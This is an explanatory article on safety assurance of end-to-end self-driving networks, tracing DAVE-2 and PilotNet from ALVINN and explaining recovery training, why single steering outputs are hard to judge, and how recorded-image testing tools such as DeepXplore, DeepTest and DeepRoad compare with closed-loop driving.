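# Safety assurance of end-to-end driving networks: DAVE-2, its successors and runtime monitors

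## What DAVE-2 is and how it learned to steer

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, directly into a driving command or a path, with no hand-written steps in between. Safety assurance means gathering evidence and using it to argue that such a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the research on assuring these networks uses the example of DAVE-2, which a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. It takes one image from a camera behind the windshield and returns one number that sets how sharply the car should turn. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues published the design in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). A year later NVIDIA was calling the same network PilotNet, and some authors write DAVE-2 as DAVE-II.

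The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's makers intend it to drive. An open-loop test runs the network on recorded data, so its output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car, real or simulated, which changes the next image. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the network while the car drives and raises an alarm when the network looks unreliable.

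### One network in place of a pipeline

The usual alternative to an end-to-end network is a chain of modules. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) divides the chain into four. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a safe route among them, and control converts the route into commands such as steering angles. Any of these modules may be a neural network (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*). Unlike in an end-to-end network, engineers define what passes from one module to the next, so after a collision with a cyclist they can check whether perception missed the cyclist or planning ignored a correct detection.

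DAVE-2's designers deliberately left out such hand-over points. Bojarski and colleagues argued that people choose intermediate goals like lane detection because they are easy for humans to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. If the whole network is trained at once, each part can learn whatever serves the final steering command. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the team's later history of the project, gives the example of a highway bridge in New Jersey. Hand-written rules would cope with the clean stretch, but probably not with the road 50 metres on, where repeated repairs had covered the surface in patches.

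The same authors accept that they gain performance but lose a detailed explanation of each output, which is awkward for an assessor. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) note in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, assigns requirements to components whose failure modes an engineer can list. An engineer cannot list the failure modes of a network whose only readable output is the steering command.

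### ALVINN and DAVE

The idea goes back to the 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a modified Chevy van. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one curvature between a sharp left and a sharp right turn. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. A later version learned in about five minutes from a person driving the van, and reached the vehicle's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

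The next project, DAVE, ran from September 2003 to June 2004, according to its page at NYU, with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues describe putting two cameras on a radio-controlled truck 50 centimetres long. A person wearing video goggles steered it around obstacles in parks, yards and construction sites. A convolutional network, the type that has since become standard for images, learned to predict that person's steering from 95,000 pairs of images. The network had about 72,000 trainable parameters. When it steered the truck in complex surroundings, the mean distance between crashes was only about 20 metres.

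DAVE steered from the current moment's images alone, because LeCun and colleagues expected a network that received several successive frames to learn to continue the current turn. A driver's steering changes slowly, so the best guess at the next steering angle is the present one, and a sequence of frames shows how fast the vehicle is turning. Such a network would match the human recordings very well but send the robot round in circles once in control. DAVE-2 also takes single images.

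Two members of the DAVE team, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in February 2015 and started again with a full-size car.

### From image to curvature

The DAVE-2 network has nine layers. Its input is an image in YUV format, which stores brightness in one plane (Y) and colour in the other two. The first layer normalises the pixel values, rescaling them to a standard range with a fixed formula that training does not change.

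Five convolutional layers follow. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across its input and computes how well each patch matches the kernel. The first three layers use 5-by-5 kernels and move them two positions at a time, which roughly halves the width and height at each layer. The last two use 3-by-3 kernels and move them one position at a time. Bojarski and colleagues chose this arrangement by trying different configurations. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, then lead to the single output. The whole network has about 250,000 parameters but 27 million connections, because each kernel applies the same weights at many places in the image. On the car's computer, it processed 30 frames per second.

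DAVE-2's designers roughly intended the convolutional layers to handle perception and the fully connected layers to handle control, but they warn that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two. An assessor therefore cannot test perception by itself.

The network outputs the curvature 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, with left turns negative and right turns positive. One reason for this choice is that curvature describes the path independently of the car. In the simple bicycle model, which Ghalan and colleagues use for their calculations, curvature equals the tangent of the front-wheel angle divided by the wheelbase. Turning the front wheels by one degree puts a Tesla Model 3, whose wheelbase is 3.005 metres, on a circle of about 172 metres radius. On a car with a wheelbase of 2.5 metres, the same angle gives a radius of about 143 metres, so a network trained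 on wheel angles from one car would steer the other wrongly.

The other reason is that the turning radius, r, is infinite on a straight road. When a car goes from a very slight left turn to a very slight right turn, the wheel barely moves, but r jumps from a large negative value to a large positive one. The curvature changes smoothly through zero, for example from −0.001 to 0.001.

Using the radius r would also distort the training, which penalises the square of each error. Mistaking a radius of 2,000 metres for one of 3,000 is harmless, because both paths are nearly straight and their curvatures differ by less than 0.0002 per metre. Mistaking 20 metres for 30 produces a curvature error a hundred times larger and could put the car off the road. Yet the squared error in r is ten thousand times larger for the harmless mistake.

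### Learning from human drivers

DAVE-2 learned by behavioural cloning, in which training adjusted the network until its output reproduced what human drivers had done in recorded situations. The recording car had left, centre and right cameras behind the windshield, and the team read the driver's steering from the car's internal data network. By 28 March 2016 they had recorded about 72 hours of driving. Most of it was in central New Jersey, with some highway driving in four other states, and conditions included rain, fog, snow, night and low sun.

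The team trained the network only on stretches where the driver was staying in a lane, and discarded lane changes and turns. They sampled ten frames per second, since a higher rate mostly adds near-duplicates, and raised the share of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Seventy-two hours at ten frames per second gives about 2.6 million images from each camera, and fewer remained after the selection.

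Training then minimised the mean squared error. If x is an image, c the recorded curvature and f(x) the network's output, the quantity to minimise is the average of

(f(x) − c)²

over all training images. Nothing in this formula refers to lane edges, other cars or collisions. Safety enters only through the example that the human drivers set, and a small average error is compatible with a few large errors in the wrong places.

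### Why the network needs recovery data

A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good human driving contain almost no images from a car that has strayed. But the trained network makes small errors. Each error moves the car slightly off the line and produces an image slightly unlike the training images, on which the next error is likely to be larger. Without some remedy, the car slowly drifts off the road. Pomerleau had already seen this problem in 1989, and his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a remedy that NVIDIA later extended. He shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each copy.

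For DAVE-2, the left and right cameras provided two shifted views. The team made all other shifts, and every rotation of the car relative to the road, by warping the nearest camera's image. They drew the size of each shift or rotation from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation twice that of human drivers. They then relabelled each altered image with the curvature that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction within two seconds. The network therefore trained on many situations and steering commands that did not come from human driving.

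The rotations mattered as much as the shifts. Before the team had a car that a computer could steer, it tested its network on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on a path near the office. Trained only on shifted images, the robot followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that the network could correct a sideways offset but not a wrong heading. They added rotated images with matching corrections, and the Husky then stayed on the path. Bojarski and colleagues report no measurements for this test, which involved one robot in one place, but the failure is the one that the theory of drift predicts.

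The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees, and the distortion grows with the shift. In 2016 the team did not think this was a big problem for training. By 2020 they were more careful, because the distortions carry information about the shift, so a network could learn to infer its correction from a bent lamp post instead of the road. To make that harder, they randomly chose which camera supplied the original image, so that the same final position came with different distortions.

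Another way to get recovery data avoids warped images but needs an expert available during training. Ghalan and colleagues let the partly trained network drive in a simulator, with a conventional path-following controller as the expert. When the network drifted off course, the controller supplied the correct steering for that position. They added these examples to the training set and repeated the process until the network kept to its lane. With either method, the network learns to recover only from the kinds of deviation included in its training data.

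### What in the image moves the steering

A network that imitates steering might rely on irrelevant parts of the image. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) looked for the parts that influence the steering. They averaged the activity within each convolutional layer, enlarged the coarse map from the top layer, multiplied it by the map of the layer below, and continued down to the size of the input image. The bright regions lay on lane markings, roadside grass and the lower edges of parked cars, but not on a nearly horizontal crosswalk line.

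To check this, they shifted only the bright regions sideways in a sample of 200 images. The median steering output changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, while shifting the background alone had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that features of the road controlled the steering in those images. The evidence is coarse, though, because the team widened each bright region by 30 pixels before shifting it, and it doesn't show what controls the steering on images unlike the training data.

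### From an angle to a path

DAVE-2 steered well enough for road tests with a safety driver, but later versions of PilotNet dropped its single output. Like many papers, the 2020 history describes this output as a steering angle, but strictly it was the curvature, which a given car converts into an angle. Bojarski and colleagues list several drawbacks of using a single steering command. It does not fully determine a real car's path, which also depends on the car's dynamics, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. It covers only the current instant, so it does not show where the car is heading next. It is also hard to combine with an obstacle detector, which works in positions and distances.

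The newer network outputs a path in three dimensions relative to the car. The training label for a path consists of 100 points spaced one metre apart. A separate controller steers along the path, so the network's output no longer depends on the vehicle. The network predicts seven paths at once: one for keeping the lane, four for the two halves of a lane change to either side, and two for taking the left or right branch where the road splits. A navigation system picks which one to follow. The network also learns to follow the centre of the lane, as marked by human labellers, instead of copying the human driver.

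A path is easier to assess than a steering angle, because one can lay it over a map and check whether it stays in the lane. However, the controller that follows the path then becomes part of the system under test. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark for end-to-end driving models, and found that in some scenarios the benchmark's default controller replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames.

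The network also grew. In the 2020 version, a single layer connecting 10,240 values to 256 units has about 2.6 million weights, ten times as many as all of DAVE-2. Today's end-to-end systems are much larger still, and some, like those in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), are vision-language-action models that output written reasoning along with a trajectory. DAVE-2 is still the network researchers usually test, because its design is public, results from other studies are available for comparison, and methods such as formal proof become computationally demanding as networks grow.

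### One name, several networks

In this research, "DAVE-2" usually means a copy that researchers have trained themselves from the design in NVIDIA's paper, not the network that NVIDIA put on the road. These copies differ from the original and from one another. Researchers very often train them in the Udacity simulator, a simple driving simulator that runs on a game engine. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with images from ten laps on each of three tracks, at no more than 30 miles per hour.

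| Network | Training data | Image | Layers as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues (2016) | About 72 hours on US roads, before selection | YUV | 5 convolutional, 3 fully connected, then the output |
| Stocco and colleagues | 41,546 images from the Udacity simulator | YUV, 66 × 200 pixels | "three CNNs" and 5 fully connected |
| Grewal and colleagues | More than 32,000 images from the Udacity simulator | YUV, 80 × 160 pixels | 5 convolutional, 5 fully connected, with dropout |
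| Ghalan and colleagues | Routes in the CARLA simulator, with a path-following controller as the expert | RGB, 66 × 200 pixels | 5 convolutional, 4 fully connected |

Some of these differences are only in how the network is described. For example, three fully connected layers become four if the output counts as a layer. Other differences change the network itself. Grewal and colleagues added dropout layers, which switch off units at random, because one of the methods they were testing needed them, and then retrained the network. Their labels are steering angles rather than curvatures. Ghalan and colleagues used the network in the table to train still smaller networks, and ran their proofs only on those.

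The copies of DAVE-2 are reasonable test subjects for comparing testing or monitoring methods, but they are much weaker evidence about real cars. A network trained on some 40,000 images of three simulated tracks may well fail earlier than the original, or on different images. A monitor that catches its failures has been tested only in the weather and lighting that the simulator can render.

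## Why a steering angle is hard to call right or wrong

An image classifier's mistakes are usually easy to identify. If people agree that a picture shows a 7 and the network outputs 1, the network is wrong, because it is required to output the label. DAVE-2 is a regression network, so it outputs a number on a continuous scale, and its labels are a much weaker guide to correctness. A recorded curvature of 0.004 per metre is what one driver did at one moment, and 0.005 might have been just as good. Stocco and colleagues conclude that there is no expected value to compare a single output of such a network with. Only the driving that results from many outputs can be judged acceptable or unacceptable.

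### Many acceptable angles

Usually, nobody knows the best steering angle for a new stretch of road. Even if someone did, it would be hard to decide in advance how far the network may deviate from it. One driver starts turning early for a bend and steers gently, while another starts late and steers harder. Both stay in the lane, but the curvatures of their paths differ widely at the start of the bend.

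LeCun and colleagues learned little about safety from comparing steering angles when they tested DAVE, the small off-road truck. They sorted the angles into left, straight and right, and compared the network's choice with the human driver's on about 32,000 pairs of test images. The two disagreed on 35.8% of them. They warn against reading this as a crash rate, because the network sometimes steered round the other side of an obstacle or turned a little earlier or later than the human, and sometimes the two angles were close but fell on either side of an arbitrary boundary. They judged from a plot of 8,000 frames that the truck would have hit very few obstacles. That was probably too generous, because it drove only about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings.

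Human driving is also an imprecise standard. In 2020 Bojarski and colleagues measured lane keeping as the root mean square of a car's distance from the lane centre. Their typical figures work out at 34 centimetres for human drivers and 20 for PilotNet in simulation. The network's straighter line counts as an error if the reference is the human's path, but as an improvement if the reference is the lane centre.

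### How small errors add up

A single wrong output does almost nothing, because the next one replaces it a thirtieth of a second later. Harm comes from a run of outputs. Suppose a car is on a straight road and the network's curvature is wrong by a constant amount e. Curvature is the change of heading per metre, so after s metres the heading is wrong by e × s radians. For small angles, the car moves sideways by about that amount for each further metre it travels. Adding up the sideways movement over a distance L gives the lateral drift

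y = e × L² / 2

A curvature error of 0.001 per metre, held for 40 metres, moves the car sideways by 0.001 × 40² / 2 = 0.8 metres. At 72 kilometres per hour this takes two seconds, during which DAVE-2 produces sixty outputs. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so its wheels reach the line.

If an error of the same size changes sign with every output, the deviations largely cancel, and after 40 metres the car is little more than a centimetre off its line. Both cases have a mean absolute error of 0.001 and the same mean squared error. A score that averages the size of errors image by image therefore cannot distinguish a harmless drive from one that leaves the lane. NVIDIA's engineers saw a mild version of this harmless case when mislabelled training data made PilotNet's predicted path jiggle from frame to frame. The car smoothed out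 much of the jitter and still drove reasonably well, though not at its best.

Errors of the same sign are probably more common, since consecutive images are nearly identical. A shadow that the network mistakes for a lane edge will still be there in the next frame. On the other hand, the formula describes a car whose error goes uncorrected. A network with good recovery training steers back as the offset grows, and the car may settle a short way from the centre, where the correction balances the error.

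Without such recovery, errors can grow. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied networks that imitate an expert's continuous actions, such as steering, and whose output varies smoothly with the input. They proved that in some control systems, even ones that damp out disturbances by themselves, the error in operation exceeds the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Earlier theory gives much slower growth for discrete choices, such as words or chess moves. The exponential growth is a worst case on specially constructed systems, and the researchers also show that plain behavioural cloning avoids it if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough. NVIDIA's shifted and rotated images have a similar purpose, although the theorem does not cover them.

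The drift formula also shows how much DAVE-2's labels for shifted images depended on engineering judgement. Bojarski and colleagues based the labels on a return within two seconds, but no single return time is correct. Because drift grows with the square of distance, allowing three seconds at the same speed would have cut the correction for a sideways shift by a factor of 2.25.

### The average of two good answers

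Sometimes the acceptable answers lie far apart, with dangerous ones between them. Suppose a car has stopped in the road ahead, with room to pass on both sides. Half the recorded drivers pass on the left with a curvature of −0.02, and half on the right with +0.02. If the network outputs c for this image, its average squared error is

½(c + 0.02)² + ½(c − 0.02)² = c² + 0.0004

This error is smallest at c = 0, which steers straight at the stopped car. Steering safely to either side gives an error of 0.0008, twice as large. More data does not help if the drivers still split evenly between left and right. If 70% of them go left, the output with the smallest error is −0.008, which moves the car only 1.6 metres to the left over 20 metres, too little for one car 1.9 metres wide to clear another.

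*Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) gives the same example of an obstacle with two ways round. In *ZipDrift*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect in a small simulation of a racing car overtaking a slower one. The network adjusts the goals of a controller instead of steering directly. The controller plans 0.15 seconds ahead, and the adjustment can favour either side. A network trained towards the average of the good adjustments crashed in 42.9% of the cases where both sides were open.

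Averaging is much less harmful when the demonstrator is consistent. A network that Zhang trained on an expert that always took the better side crashed in 0.5% of all test cases, compared with 16.5% when the expert chose at random between nearly equal sides. LeCun's team had asked its driver to be consistent, for example by always turning at about the same distance from an obstacle. NVIDIA asked its drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as they usually did, and different people's habits are unlikely to match.

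Averaging matters less in plain lane following, since DAVE-2's designers removed lane changes and turns from the training data. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared a regression network with networks that can represent several answers at once. On three difficult stretches, the regression network had a swerve rate towards side roads of 89%, the highest of any model, though each type of network made only nine passes over these stretches. The others swerved less but needed no fewer interventions over the whole route, because few places on it offered a real choice. The regression network minimised absolute error instead of squared error, but this gives no protection when the training answers are split evenly between −0.02 and +0.02, because every output in that range then scores the same.

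A network can also swerve at a fork simply because its input images lack detail. PilotNet used to swerve at motorway exits, which were barely visible in its images. After NVIDIA's engineers gave the distant road more pixels, the car drove smoothly past the exits.

### No measure of confidence

An output of 0 for the stopped car looks the same as one for an empty, straight road. A bare regression network returns one number, with no indication of how far to trust it. A classifier produces a score for each label, although Stocco and colleagues warn that in complex networks these scores are unreliable measures of confidence.

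ALVINN's output contained more information. In the later version, Pomerleau trained 30 output units to form a hill of activation around the correct direction, and interpreted the hill as a probability distribution. If some drivers had steered left and others right, such a network could have produced two hills. The steering rule used the centre of the hill around the most active unit, so the van would have steered to one side instead of down the middle. A mixture density network, a newer way to do this, outputs several candidate values, each with a weight and a width. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* recommends one for the obstacle problem, but notes that it can make training unstable.

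Even a full distribution over steering angles mainly describes how much the recorded drivers differed. It does not show whether the network was trained on images like the current one, and a network may well produce a single narrow peak for a snow-covered road it has never encountered. Detecting unfamiliar images requires another signal. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes an early attempt in which the network also reconstructed its input image, and a poor reconstruction marked the steering as unreliable. SelfOracle, the runtime monitor that Stocco and colleagues built, also relies on reconstructed images.

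### Three substitute requirements

Because the labels do not determine which outputs are wrong, testers have to write their own requirement. They use a tolerance band around a reference angle, a relation between the outputs for related images, or a requirement on the whole car's behavior.

With a tolerance band, an output passes if it differs from the reference by no more than some limit ε. This needs only recordings, but there is no good way to choose ε, because the right limit depends on how long an error lasts, and a test on single images cannot show that. If the car has m metres to spare and the error lasts L metres, the drift formula gives a limit of 2m/L². With 0.8 metres to spare, the limit is 0.001 per metre if the error lasts 40 metres, 0.004 if it lasts 20 and 0.016 if it lasts 10. A network also fails if it steers round an obstacle on the side the human did not take.

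*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) shows that a network can predict steering angles within tolerance and still drive badly. The average error of the steering network Chauffeur was within tolerance in 75 of 90 scenarios. In 57 of those 75, the car strayed too far from the lane centre when the network steered it in simulation. All 15 scenarios with larger errors also failed in simulation, so only a large error reliably predicted the simulated result. In one scenario, the error was below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. This is unsurprising, because by the drift formula a constant one-degree error at the front wheels takes a typical family car that far off centre in little more than 20 metres.

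Testers can check how a network's outputs for two images relate without knowing the correct steering angle for either. If x is an image, x′ shows the same road in light rain, and f is the network, the steering should hardly change, so a tester can require |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε. If x′ is the mirror image of an empty road, the curvature should keep its size and change its sign. Testers can create any number of such pairs from unlabelled images. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, define a related property, local resilience, which requires every input sufficiently close to a given one to produce the same output or a similar one. However, a network that outputs 0 for every image satisfies both the rain and mirror relations, although it cannot steer around a bend. Some changes to an image should also change the steering, for instance when snow covers a lane edge. And a permitted difference of 0.001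 in curvature causes the same 0.8-metre drift as before if it persists for 40 metres.

The third substitute is to judge the network by how the whole system behaves, rather than by individual outputs. Stocco and colleagues say that a network misbehaves in a test scenario if its outputs cause the system that contains it to break one of the system's requirements. These requirements may include comfort, such as a limit on jerky steering. Their own study covered collisions and cars leaving the road. Under this definition, a car may take a bend early or late and pass an obstacle on either side, as long as it arrives safely.

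Someone still has to choose the requirement, and that choice affects what counts as a failure. DAVE-2's simulator recorded a failure when the car was more than one metre from the lane centre. By 2020 Bojarski and colleagues counted a failure when any wheel touched a lane boundary. They called it naive to use a large distance from the human driver's path instead, because that measure doesn't work on wide roads or where the human was off centre. A drift of 0.8 metres in a 3.5-metre lane passes the one-metre test but fails the wheel test if the car is wide enough.

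A requirement on the whole car also leaves out near misses, unless someone adds them, and it does not identify the image at which the driving began to go wrong. The words "because of" in the definition also require someone to establish the cause, since a car may leave its lane because its controller reacted late or another driver forced it out. The result holds for one car in one scenario and requires a closed-loop test. *Comfortably Stuck* says that safety confines such tests to simulation, although NVIDIA also ran them on public roads with a safety driver.

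### Judging a path instead of an angle

Later versions of PilotNet output a path, which partly solves this problem. A path covers many metres, so a persistent error is visible in a single output as a line that leaves the lane. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) used a model of the car's motion to convert both predicted and recorded control commands into paths. The differences between these paths tracked closed-loop success better than errors in steering or acceleration alone. Testers can also check a path against its surroundings without any human reference. *NTR* (2026) lists such checks for the NavSim benchmark, including whether the car avoids collisions, stays within the drivable area, obeys traffic lights and keeps to the lane.

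Many paths can be acceptable in the same situation. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings of rare situations, collected for the robotaxi company Waymo. For a critical moment in a recording, raters picked three different paths from usually fewer than twelve candidates and scored each of the three from 0 to 10. A network's path gets the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At higher speeds, that means within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds. Beyond those limits the score falls, but never below 4.

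This is still a tolerance band, with three references instead of one. Raters cannot list every good path, and the minimum score is generous. A network that turned right where all three rated paths turned left still got 4. But the extra references matter. Across 19 submissions to the benchmark, the average distance from the recorded path correlated only mildly with the raters' score.

Lane and road edges are not absolute limits either. Xu and colleagues argue that a car may reasonably leave the road partway to avoid an accident, which an automatic check would penalise heavily. In one of their examples, the rated paths included staying in the lane and changing lanes, and the network's path ran between them at high speed. Xu and colleagues do not establish the cause, but averaging would produce such a path. The network also issues a new path every moment, so its outputs still form a chain. *Stabilizing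 Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) warns that inconsistency between successive paths can destabilise the controller that follows them.

### A function specified only by examples

Safety engineers start from a hazard, such as leaving the lane, and write down what each component must do to prevent it. They then link every test to one of these requirements. A conventional lane detector, for example, might have to locate the lane edge to within 10 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres in daylight. If nobody has tested this, engineers can see from the records that the test is missing. According to Rueß and Burton, current safety standards assume that engineers specify the correct behaviour completely before the system goes into operation.

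DAVE-2's specification is a very large set of images, each labelled with a steering value. Rueß and Burton describe such data as interpolation points, which fix the desired output at certain inputs, while training determines the outputs for inputs in between. The specification has no written requirements, such as how to respond to cyclists at dusk, that a reviewer could check for omissions or poor wording. It also includes the drivers' mistakes and does not distinguish them from good driving.

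For modular systems, Rueß and Burton propose working backwards. Engineers define the car's safe states, calculate what information the controller needs to keep the car in those states, and make that the requirement on perception. Rueß and Burton mention NVIDIA's network as an exception to the usual separation of perception from planning. With DAVE-2, the backward calculation has to stop at the steering output. The drift formula does give a range of safe curvatures for a car at a known position with known room to spare. But the network's input is an image, so someone would still have to specify which images correspond to which positions, which the designers left the network to learn from examples.

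*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), written at the car-parts maker DENSO, suggests treating the test data as the requirement and the training data as the design. Before training, the developers and their customer would agree on a mix of conditions and a required performance for each. The paper's example has 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Listing the conditions makes some gaps visible again, such as a missing entry for snow. But the example concerns a classifier that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles, so the required performance can be a percentage of right answers. For a steering network, the developers would instead have to specify a tolerance band, a relation between images or a limit on the whole car's behaviour, and accept what their choice leaves out.

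## Testing the network on recorded images

The usual first test of a steering network is an open-loop comparison with the human driver, on recordings that engineers kept out of the training data. If a recording has n images, with human steering angles a₁ to aₙ and network outputs f₁ to fₙ, the mean absolute error is

(|f₁ − a₁| + … + |fₙ − aₙ|) / n

The root mean square error squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root, so large mistakes count for more.

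Many researchers use the same recordings, which Udacity published for a competition in 2016. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, by Haq, Shin and colleagues, describes one video with 33,808 training images and another with 5,614 test images. Three networks from the competition, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, had mean absolute errors of 0.9 to 1.4 degrees on the test video. At 20 frames per second, that video lasts less than five minutes, and the sun shines throughout, so these errors don't measure how the networks perform in rain or snow or at night.

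Some ways of reporting the error also make it look better than it is. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports accuracies of 99.91%, 99.94% and 99.96% for three variants of DAVE-2, calculated as one minus the mean squared error. The result depends on the unit of the angle, so it is not a percentage of right answers. If the unit is 25 degrees, as in some work with these recordings, the first network's typical error is 0.75 degrees. With the same errors expressed in degrees, its accuracy would be 44%.

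### Generating harder images

Recording every kind of weather and lighting is slow and expensive, so from 2017 researchers wrote programs that turn ordinary images into harder ones. The altered images have no recorded human steering angle to compare with the network's, and each program handles this differently.

DeepXplore searches for images on which networks disagree. It starts with an image on which several networks agree and picks one of the networks at random. It then changes the image in small steps, each calculated to push that network's output away from the others'. The steps are also meant to activate neurons that earlier test images left inactive. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test image activates. Ten random images ran every line of the driving networks' code but activated less than 4% of the neurons.

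For the three DAVE-2 variants, the program started from 2,000 images and found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 altered images that caused disagreement. In this experiment, it could only brighten or darken the whole image. Finding the first image that caused disagreement took about half a second on a laptop.

Steering often has more than one right answer, so disagreement between networks doesn't always show that one of them is wrong. The method also misses any mistake that all the networks share. *DeepXplore* considers shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently, but these three had similar designs and the same training data. If that data contained no snow, all three could fail on snow in the same way. As the paper warns, the counts don't measure quality either, because tiny changes to one bad image produce many more with the same cause.

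DeepTest needs only one network. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, altered images in ways that should leave the steering nearly unchanged. They shifted, rotated, blurred and brightened them, among other things, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. Their rule compares the output for the altered image, f(x′), with the human's angle for the original, a:

(f(x′) − a)² ≤ λ × MSE

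Here MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. The tolerance is therefore wider for a network that was already inaccurate.

Tian and colleagues list an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur, with angles in units of 25 degrees. If the human drove straight ahead (a = 0) and the network outputs 0.4, or 10 degrees, for the foggy version of the image, the squared error is 0.16. With λ = 5 the limit is 0.30, so the network passes. Yet a car with a three-metre wheelbase, held at that wheel angle, would drift 0.8 metres sideways in little more than five metres of travel.

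The listed figure of 0.06 may be a root mean square error rather than a mean squared error (MSE), since Haq and colleagues give Chauffeur's published root mean square error as 0.058. If so, the MSE is 0.0036, the limit falls to 0.018 and the same output fails. The largest permitted error is 13.7 degrees if 0.06 is the MSE and 3.4 degrees if it is the root mean square error.

With the tolerance λ set to 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors in three networks: Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo, which contains two sub-networks modelled on NVIDIA's design. Fog caused 4,448 of the errors, 4,112 of them in Rambo, and rain caused 741, most of them in Chauffeur. The researchers reviewed the reported errors and judged 130 to be false positives. The totals depend heavily on λ. For rain, the count falls from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. Comparing networks or types of weather at the same λ makes sense,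 but the total alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a network is.

For the simpler changes, such as rotation, the researchers counted errors only if the change left the network's average error close to its original value. They wanted to exclude cases like a 30-degree rotation, which may change the correct steering. But this filter also excludes any harmless change that makes the network fail on most images, and a tester would want to know about those failures.

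DeepTest also used neuron coverage to choose combinations of changes to the images. The evidence that coverage tracks different driving behaviour is uneven. Coverage had a correlation of 0.78 with the steering angle for Epoch but about −0.1 for the other two networks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) thought DeepTest's fog and rain looked unrealistic, so in *DeepRoad* they used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it on sunny Udacity images and on YouTube frames, 1,000 of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain. The method didn't need pictures of the same road in both conditions. They then compared each driving network's steering for the sunny original with its steering for the generated version.

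At a tolerance of 10 degrees, Autumn, whose convolutional layers are arranged in the same way as DAVE-2's, produced 11,635 inconsistent outputs in snow, compared with 4,839 for Chauffeur and 334 for Rwightman. In rain the counts were 5,279, 710 and 656, respectively. Autumn's count in rain was still 5,279 at a tolerance of 40 degrees, so all those outputs had changed by more than 40 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier images. There is another possible explanation. Autumn first calculates how the picture moves from one frame to the next, and DeepRoad alters each frame separately. If the generated rain flickers between frames, it could corrupt that calculation in a way that real rain would not. The researchers judged the realism of single images by eye, which would not reveal this. (A later form of DeepRoad also checks input images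 while the car drives, and Stocco and colleagues used it as a rival to their own monitor.)

Researchers have also misled steering networks with altered roadside objects, so weather and lighting are not the only sources of hard images.

All three programs quickly found real sensitivities in the networks. But no network drove in these experiments, so claims that the errors could cause fatal crashes are based on individual wrong steering angles. A car might recover from many of these errors within a few frames.

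### Does a low error predict good driving?

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks and measured both their errors on recorded images and their driving. They varied the amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours), the number of layers, the cameras and the training method. Each network drove 25 routes in the CARLA simulator, among other cars and pedestrians. The main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data.

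The researchers kept the half of the results with the lowest offline error and calculated how strongly that error correlated with the share of routes completed. For mean squared error on ordinary recordings from a forward camera, the correlation was 0.39, ignoring the sign, so the error accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success. Leaving out the worst half probably lowered the figure, because the remaining networks were more alike. But this is the relevant comparison, because an assessor usually has to choose between reasonably good networks.

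One network crashed on every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while another with a similar average error completed most of its trials. The difference in steering that mattered was brief, so it had little effect on the average error.

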